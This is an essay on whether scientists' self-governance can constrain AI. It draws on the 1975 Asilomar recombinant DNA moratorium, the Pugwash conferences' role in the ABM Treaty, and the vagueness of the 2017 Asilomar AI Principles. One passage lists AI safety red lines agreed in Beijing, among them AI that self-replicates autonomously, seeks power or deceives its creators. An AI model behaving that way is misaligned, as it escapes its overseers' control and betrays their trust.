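# Asilomar 1975, Pugwash and the Asilomar AI Principles: can scientists' self-governance constrain AI?

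## The 1975 Asilomar conference and the pause in recombinant DNA research

Scientists have tried several times to limit the dangers of their own work without waiting for a law. Biologists paused some of their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and wrote safety rules for them in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Starting in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash conferences to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles for AI. Do these precedents show that scientists can restrain their own field?

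Of the three cases, the biologists' pause in recombinant DNA research is the most direct evidence on self-restraint, because only they stopped doing experiments they wanted to do. The Pugwash scientists advised governments, which owned the weapons and made the decisions. The 2017 group stated shared aims, and nobody had to stop anything to sign.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually to copy the result inside a bacterium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing one of the earliest such experiments. He planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to use the virus to carry those genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the hybrid would also multiply in *E. coli*,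 a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a gut bacterium. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but most of the colleagues he then consulted sided with Pollack, and that autumn he shelved the *E. coli* step. Mertz gave up what would have been her thesis project. She said later that she did not want to be responsible for that kind of danger, even at odds of one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

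The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut the same way. At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome and can sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid held a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Two worried listeners went to the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request, which ran in *Science* that September.

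The Academy referred the problem to Berg. By then, other laboratories were asking him and Cohen for plasmids. Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus work bound nobody else, and some of the people asking planned to do that work themselves. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and released its recommendations in July. The document, now known as the Berg letter, carried eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen, who had the most obvious interest in carrying on. The signatories proposed a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work, and they defined the work narrowly:

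- **Defer** building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains lacked.
- **Defer** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
- **Weigh carefully**, but do not necessarily defer, joining animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or phages (viruses that infect bacteria).

The halt was to last until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

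### The conference

Berg chose the guests himself. About 90 Americans attended, along with some 60 scientists from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Almost all were molecular biologists with a stake in the work. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

The participants argued for three days. A panel on plasmids presented a long and cautious classification of experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that it might become legislation. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and a signatory of the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. The panel on animal viruses thought that existing rules for cancer laboratories would mostly be enough. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented in writing, and a day later the panel moved somewhat closer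 to his position.

On the last evening a group of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the scientists' experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, collects many of the participants' recollections. Berg told its author, Katja Grace, that several scientists "blanched" during the session. He thought it changed the outcome, because people who had been inclined to shrug and carry on now accepted that they had to recommend something.

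The organisers wrote a draft overnight. They had meant to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it, but the next morning Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, proposed a vote on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Near noon, as the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. One participant counted about four hands against. Lederberg, Watson and Cohen account for three, and two other scientists, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, each remembered voting against it too.

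The margin probably overstates the agreement a little. The organisers kept editing the text, and Robert Sinsheimer, a participant who favoured caution, complained that the published version differed significantly from the draft shown to participants. Cohen said years later that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them. Still, on 28 February, the day after the conference closed, NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

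### Matching containment to risk

The organisers' final report, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), rests on the principle that the more dangerous an experiment might be, the harder it should be for its products to escape. Physical containment relies on barriers in the laboratory. In biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, researchers weaken the host bacterium, or the vector (the plasmid or phage that carries the foreign DNA into it), so that neither can survive outside the laboratory. The organisers set out four levels of containment.

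| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should not be appreciably more harmful than the old | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
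| Moderate | Some probability of a significantly harmful organism | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts and vectors |

The organisers placed some experiments above these levels and said that nobody should do them yet: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture able to make harmful products. They admitted that they were guessing which level each experiment belonged in. They expected to revise the levels up or down, and wanted protection to be strictest at the start.

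NIH's advisory committee spent sixteen months turning this into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. According to NIH (1976), the guidelines set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar statement, though the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes them as a formal version of the Asilomar report. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed and isolated facility. Biological containment for *E. coli* had three levels. EK1 used the standard laboratory strain. EK2 used a weakened system in which no more than about one in a hundred million of the foreign genes should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had also confirmed in animals and other natural settings. Every experiment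 needed both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier would hold if the other failed.

Berg's shelved plan to grow SV40 DNA in *E. coli* shows how the scheme worked. In July 1974 it was on the list of experiments to defer. From February 1975 a researcher could do it in a moderate-risk laboratory if the host and vector had been shown to grow poorly outside. Such systems were still under development, so the pause in effect continued for the complete virus, although purified pieces that had been shown not to turn cells cancerous could go into existing vectors. Under the 1976 guidelines the same experiment required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, which left P4, and few P4 facilities existed. SV40 by itself needed only the equivalent of P2. NIH therefore required two more levels of physical protection because of what the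 virus might do in a new host. Once a researcher had isolated a copied fragment and shown that it lacked harmful genes, the work could move down to P3 with EK2.

The other half of Berg's plan was to use SV40 to carry harmless foreign genes into animal cells. This required P4 containment if the cells would produce virus particles and P3 if they would not, because an infected worker can carry a virus out of the laboratory, whereas cells in a dish rarely escape.

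### Who complied, and why

Admirers of Asilomar tend to conflate the moratorium, which lasted seven months and was never enforced, with the guidelines, which lasted for decades and which NIH enforced through its funding.

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, and Grace reaches the same conclusion. But her evidence for full compliance is the word of Berg and Singer, who organised the effort and had reason to be proud of it. There is some support from other scientists. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop plasmid experiments already under way in his laboratory. Watson, who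 came to regard the whole effort as a mistake, complained about a couple of years in which he could not do the experiments he wanted, which suggests that he complied.

Compliance with the moratorium was probably very high, but in the same few years scientists from some of the same circles broke another safety commitment. Lewis, the dissenter on the virus panel, worked at NIH on hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and he persuaded the agency to share them only with researchers who signed a memorandum promising precautions. Fredrickson records that a number of the signatories failed to keep the promise.

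The moratorium held for several reasons. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees suspects made a voluntary consensus easier. The sponsors were people whose good opinion mattered. Sheldon Krimsky, the controversy's leading historian, wrote that the signatories read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The feared accidents were speculative but easy to picture, and experiments already under way might cause them. Researchers also gave up little, because the halt covered only a few kinds of experiment and a conference was due to review it within months. The committee had kept it narrow partly so that colleagues would accept it.

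Fear of legislation also mattered, though more for the rules agreed at Asilomar than for the pause. Brenner repeatedly warned the conference that the public would condemn inaction as self-serving and that government would step in. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were all trying to stop any interest in legislation. The lawyers' session came seven months into the moratorium, so it can explain the vote at Asilomar but not why laboratories had stopped work the previous summer.

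The guidelines depended less on goodwill, because a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. An applicant had to estimate the hazard and state the containment, the university had to certify its facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked both along with the science. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had applied the same rules to their own grantees. The rules did not bind companies. By Berg's account companies followed them anyway, though he has since warned that publicly funded scientists should act before commercial interests become involved.

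Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary ban in 1976. NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1995, Berg and Singer reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

### What the case leaves untested

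That good outcome weakens Asilomar as a precedent. Grace judges that the dangers the scientists set out to avert were close to non-existent. Their caution was not foolish, since a small chance of an epidemic can justify a seven-month delay, but nobody learned whether the precautions would have worked. They might well have fallen short. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group had retested the supposedly crippled *E. coli* and found that it could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in guts and sewers. Grace also points out that halving the rate of escapes helps a lot if the organism causes stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation and something gets out every month, halving the rate only delays the disaster by a month.

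We also don't know what the scientists would have done if the work had looked seriously dangerous and still been worth doing. Grace thinks they could have moved experiments into stricter categories, but leaves open whether they would have shut down a large part of their field. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. Some participants believed that nobody should ever constrain research. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues readily saw the risk in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose concerns started the debate, admitted that he felt free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique, and that otherwise he would probably have found a rationalisation.

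Berg described the copying of "really nasty things", the experiments that stayed off limits longest, as outside the mainstream, so the ban had little effect on most biologists' work. Asilomar shows that scientists will delay valuable work for some months and then accept expensive precautions to resume it. Nobody asked them to give up a valuable line of work for good, so Asilomar does not show that they would have done so.

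### Who got to decide

Critics also objected to the guest list and the agenda. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group. The signatories, who were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, argued that their profession could not regulate this work wisely alone and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Baltimore had announced at the opening session that biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering were off the agenda.

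Krimsky objected that most participants came from disciplines that stood to gain from the research, with few from the health sciences and none representing environmental interests. He thought the organisers feared losing control of the issues if they admitted a wider range of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* article for the fiftieth anniversary, that self-governance may win scientists public acquiescence and protect their autonomy for a while, but has bred distrust in the long run. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes the scientists as performing responsibility in front of witnesses, announcing their own restraint before anyone outside could impose it.

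Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, reply that they left the wider questions out deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still remote. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to questions its participants could answer as scientists. Berg added that similar attempts over stem cells and genetically modified food failed when ethics, religion and politics entered the discussion. The narrow scope is a convincing explanation of why 150 people reached agreement in four days.

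That answers only half the complaint, because the organizers could have kept the agenda narrow and still invited a wider range of experts. The *Summary Statement* acknowledges that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that molecular biologists did not generally do that research. Kourilsky, one of the dissenting voters, regretted the absence of ecologists. More people from infectious disease and ecology could have discussed the same safety questions with better knowledge and less to gain from the answer.

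In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy tried a broader format at the same site, with 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Campos opened with three rival memories of 1975, which Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist manoeuvre to escape oversight. The 2025 meeting gave some support to the third view. GMWatch reported that some applicants had failed to get in, and a critical attendee writing for the same site heard one scientist say, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". The summit published "entreaties", public appeals that needed endorsement by only 10% of attendees. That threshold gave minorities a voice that Science for the People never had in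 1975, but an entreaty may represent very few attendees, and a laboratory can ignore it far more easily than a statement that almost everyone present had voted for.

Biologists have also made a more demanding request of one another, which is not to build mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. GMWatch notes that some of those who want the research stopped were involved in it themselves. The Asilomar conference lifted the pause on recombinant DNA research after seven months, but no similar conference is scheduled for mirror life.

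## The Pugwash conferences and scientists' influence on nuclear policy

At the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, scientists from rival countries discussed which limits on weapons both sides might accept, then went home and tried to persuade their governments. The conferences set no rules for their members' research because physicists who feared nuclear war in the 1950s, unlike the biologists at Asilomar, could not remove the danger by pausing their own work.

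### The manifesto and the first meeting

The philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London on 9 July 1955, warning that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's survival and calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Signing it had been Albert Einstein's last public act. The youngest signatory, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, chaired the launch. Rotblat had moved from Poland to Britain in 1939 and in 1944 joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He resigned once it seemed unlikely that Nazi Germany would get one, and his colleagues went on to complete the bomb. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, writes that no other scientist left the project for moral reasons during the war.

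The organisers struggled to pay for a conference. Most of the rich people they approached sent small sums or refused, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019). Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born businessman, offered to pay if they met at his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, gathered there in July 1957.

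Participants came as individuals and spoke mostly off the record, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it. Diplomats call this unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy. It depended on participants whose governments listened to them. At times the American delegates kept in close contact with the White House, partly to show their Soviet counterparts that they were worth talking to. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023) quotes a 1972 internal Soviet assessment that the meetings were valuable because participants knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies dealing with them.

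### From an American argument to a Soviet position

Supporters credit Pugwash with a long list of treaties. For the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, Street points to a 1962 Pugwash meeting where American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of the "black box", a sealed instrument that would monitor seismic activity remotely. The meeting may have helped the negotiations. But the treaty left underground tests legal, and those were the tests that seismic instruments were most needed to detect, so it had little need for the meeting's best-known idea.

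The evidence is better for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from using them to defend their whole territory. It allowed each country two sites, and from 1974 only one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The reasons for banning missile defences were not obvious. American scientists had concluded that such defences would make the world more dangerous in two ways. A country facing a defended rival could respond most cheaply by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm the defence, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also give an advantage to whichever side struck first in a crisis, because it would then have to intercept only a weakened retaliation. If both sides knew this, each would have a reason to attack before the other did.

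Soviet scientists at first doubted the argument for keeping both sides able to retaliate. It was unfamiliar to them because their country's military still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. Evangelista traced what happened next in his book *Unarmed Forces*, for which he gained access to archives in Moscow. Rani Martin (2022) re-examined his evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

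In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was, by most accounts, deeply sceptical of the American case. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who had met him before and after this change credited those meetings. Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences, some of it in a smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of them. Martin argues that Pugwash still deserves the credit, because Soviet and American scientists had no personal networks with each other until the conferences created them.

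At the 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Political leaders in Moscow noticed the disagreement, and that December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. Scientists in the Pugwash circle had personal and institutional links to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to the commission that handled arms control. The Soviet government later defended limits in the Americans' terms, in public and in private talks, and signed the treaty in 1972.

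There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Brezhnev or the other leaders. Soviet policymaking was secret, so one would expect a thin record even if they did talk, but historians have to infer the conversations from access and timing. The Soviet government may also have borrowed the American vocabulary simply to make negotiation easier.

### Reasons for doubt

Soviet leaders had their own reasons to sign. They wanted an arms-control agreement with Washington, their missile-defence projects had gone badly, and American officials could have explained the strategic argument without scientists' help. Martin thinks it about equally likely that they had already given up on the technology and would have agreed to limits anyway, or that they still had hopes for it and the scientists' concerns were crucial. Evangelista favours the second view. So even on a sympathetic reading,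 there is roughly an even chance that Pugwash was decisive in its best-documented case.

Evangelista himself lists other pressures towards restraint, including rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and, mainly in the United States, popular activism. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. If he is right, activists outside the conferences also deserve some of the credit for the treaties.

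The Soviet delegates were not independent either. Their government controlled who could attend, monitored them and, especially in the early years, hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Evangelista identifies one Soviet participant as a KGB agent. Other governments interfered too. The essays in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino et al., 2019) describe how China controlled its delegation and how the US State Department barred some government advisers from bilateral meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism.

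Closeness to governments also narrowed what the scientists discussed. In the 1960s Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point. The ABM Treaty was also based on deterrence, since its purpose was to keep each country able to destroy the other.

By the usual estimates, the world had roughly 6,000 nuclear warheads when the first conference met in 1957 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The Soviet stockpile more than doubled after the ABM Treaty, although the treaty was supposed to remove a reason for building warheads. Martin doubts that the stockpile would have grown much faster without the treaty, and points out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had near-term plans for the nationwide missile defence it prohibited.

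### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of Pugwash can reply that in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy. A Soviet physicist could read American articles, but their case against missile defence was based on American interests. In person, an American could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, and return to the argument the following year.

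Soviet state control also had an unintended benefit, because the government that monitored its delegates heard the ideas they brought home. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

The ABM Treaty was part of the first bilateral arms-control deal between the superpowers, and many historians think it made later agreements easier. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Karnofsky points to Yevgeny Velikhov, a Pugwash participant who advised Gorbachev. After President Reagan announced a space-based missile defence programme in 1983, Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists whose studies recommended cheap countermeasures rather than a copy of the American system, according to Physics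 Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

Some of the testimony deserves less weight. In the 1972 Soviet assessment, Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group, so he had a strong incentive to overstate Pugwash's influence.

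The Nobel Peace Prize is limited evidence that Pugwash influenced nuclear policy. In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee honoured Pugwash and Rotblat jointly for "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international ...". The prize recognised efforts rather than results, and it came 23 years after the ABM Treaty, so it cannot show why Brezhnev agreed to that treaty. The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, treat the prize as one sign that Pugwash mattered politically, but they conclude only that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant records remain classified. Even Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a chapter on the organisation, refer to its "modest impact on world politics".

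Pugwash most plausibly helped Soviet leaders understand and accept a limit that they already had other reasons to want. That would still be a remarkable return on a small budget. American Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, and it usually operated on about half that.

### An AI Pugwash

In 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, a former head of the body that coordinates internet addresses, called for a new Pugwash in *AI's Pugwash Moment*. They wanted scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Since dozens of frameworks already existed, the new movement would mostly connect the people behind them and get the necessary measures adopted. They thought the world would still need an institution with the power to make and carry out decisions.

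A year later, *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (Chehadé, 2024) proposed something much smaller, a group of no more than two dozen scientists shielded from special interests, geopolitical pressure and the profit motive. They would write the framework, companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would enforce it only where necessary.

A panel of fully independent scientists would resemble Asilomar more than Pugwash. The Pugwash scientists did not write rules for others to adopt, and they were not shielded from geopolitics. An American argument reached Moscow through their connections. An independent panel might win more public trust, but it would need another way to reach policymakers.

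The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to the original Pugwash conferences. Through them, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, brings together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group first met in England in 2023. In Beijing in 2024, it agreed on red lines: nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

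Later in 2024 the group met in Venice and turned to enforcement. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, published its recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, with stricter checks once a model came close. They proposed an international body that would coordinate national safety authorities and eventually use access to markets to pressure countries that ignored its standards. They also asked for independent safety and verification funds that would grow to a third of AI research and development spending. Like Pugwash, the group needs governments to act on its advice.

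Official talks have since begun. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

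The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice group called for, but governments could easily have thought of it themselves. Showing that the scientists contributed would require evidence of who briefed whom. For the ABM Treaty, Soviet archives provided only part of that evidence, even decades later.

Evangelista questions whether the Soviet–American experience can be repeated with China, even for nuclear weapons. Chinese and American citizens have far more contact than Soviet and American citizens did, so meetings between scientists are less special. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice over the objections of the security establishment. The same questions apply to the AI dialogues.

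### States held the weapons, companies hold the models

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works generally justify the comparison by noting that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could cause harm on a global scale. They also list large differences: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI is advancing faster, and there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

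The most important difference between the Pugwash case and AI is that states controlled nuclear weapons from early on, whereas private companies dominate AI. Once Brezhnev accepted limits on missile defence, no Soviet company could defy him by building a nationwide system. A government that accepts a red line for AI must still get its companies to observe it, and must be confident that the other country's companies are doing the same.

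Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it can show what to avoid. One work in her review contrasts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. This fits the ABM case, where the scientists' argument reached leaders who already had reasons to agree. An AI Pugwash might achieve little until Washington and Beijing both see an advantage in restraint, though it could prepare proposals for that moment.

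Pugwash's own work on AI avoids much of the difficulty of constraining companies because it focuses on weapons that states still hold. Companies may supply the software, but governments decide whether to use it in their nuclear forces. On 13 July 2026 Pugwash gathered 20 specialists in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. It also helped organise a conference, held over the next three days, for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War.

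## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017. It chose the site deliberately, and reporters noticed the parallel with 1975. Metz's *Wired* article opened with the geneticists who had met there that year. They had met to decide how to end a halt that was already in force, whereas the AI researchers had not halted any work. The institute hoped to discover the field's shared vision for AI, "should it exist" (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017).

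### The guests and the vote

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 participants. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Elon Musk, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also attended, along with economists, lawyers, philosophers and a film actor. Katja Grace, who had published her study of the 1975 conference two years earlier, was there as well. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, helped pay for the meeting.

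Before the conference, the organisers read earlier reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, listed the views they found and merged the overlapping ones into draft principles. They then surveyed the guests and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants how much they supported each version and kept only those with at least 90% support, which left 23 principles.

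This procedure was more careful than the show of hands in 1975, when Cohen complained that he had not seen the wording. But a 90% threshold favours principles that require nobody to give anything up. Sixteen objectors could have blocked a principle, and the programme lists about 20 speakers from technology companies and from OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. There is no sign that they voted as a bloc, but a proposal to stop some line of work would have needed many of their votes.

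The first five principles concern research: its goals, its funding, and how researchers should deal with policymakers and one another. Thirteen more, on ethics and values, range from privacy to autonomous weapons. The last five cover longer-term issues, including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), four bear most directly on restraint:

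- Principle 5, on races: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
- Principle 9, on responsibility: designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape them.
- Principle 22, on AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity: such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
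- Principle 23, on the common good: superintelligence should serve only ethical ideals that many people hold in common, and developers should build it "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and the total has since reached 5,720. Musk and Hassabis signed, as did Guruduth Banavar, then a vice-president at IBM Research. People signed as individuals, so an executive's signature did not commit the company.

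### Could an outsider spot a breach?

The moratorium in the 1974 Berg letter was specific enough that everyone, including any scientist tempted to break it, knew what a breach would look like. The letter named the materials, for example DNA from an animal virus joined to a plasmid. If a biologist published such an experiment, the methods section would show what had gone into the molecule, and the laboratory's notebooks would show when. Nobody had to judge whether the work had been dangerous. Secret work would have been harder to catch, since nobody inspected laboratories, and the letter's request to weigh some other experiments carefully was too loose to check at all.

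Suppose an AI company hears that a competitor is about to release a model and cuts its own safety testing from three months to three weeks. Whether this breaks principle 5 depends on the safety standard, and the principle specifies none. The company could say that it had learned to test faster, that it did cooperate because its researchers publish papers, or that it had offered to do more and its rivals had refused. Most of the evidence would be inside the company, but even an honest employee who had read every document could not say whether the company had complied.

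Signatories noticed the problem at the time. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) reported that Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought principle 5 would be "quite difficult to police", except by people accepting it. The same article quotes Musk on the incentive to break it: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, similarly complained that principle 18, which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, lacked "any operational form". He pointed out that a race involves two sides, so each can blame the other.

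The other principles on restraint are no easier to apply. Principle 22 identifies a kind of system but sets no standard for "strict", so a developer can go on building such systems under whatever controls it considers strict. Principle 23 depends largely on the developer's purpose, and few companies would admit to building superintelligence for their own benefit alone.

The difference in wording helps to explain why biologists could comply with the 1974 request while AI researchers mainly endorsed the 2017 text. Social pressure works on identifiable acts. A biologist who joined a tumour virus to a plasmid during the moratorium risked the contempt of Berg and most of the field. Principle 5 did not require signatories to give up anything specific, so colleagues had little basis for criticising anyone.

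Vague wording also made it easy for people who disagreed to sign the same document. Principle 19 is that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed, took this to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for it. Weld signed too, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was imminent, a worry he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. He told the institute he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, but he did so because he agreed with the spirit of the principles and thought it important to move forward, even with an imperfect list.

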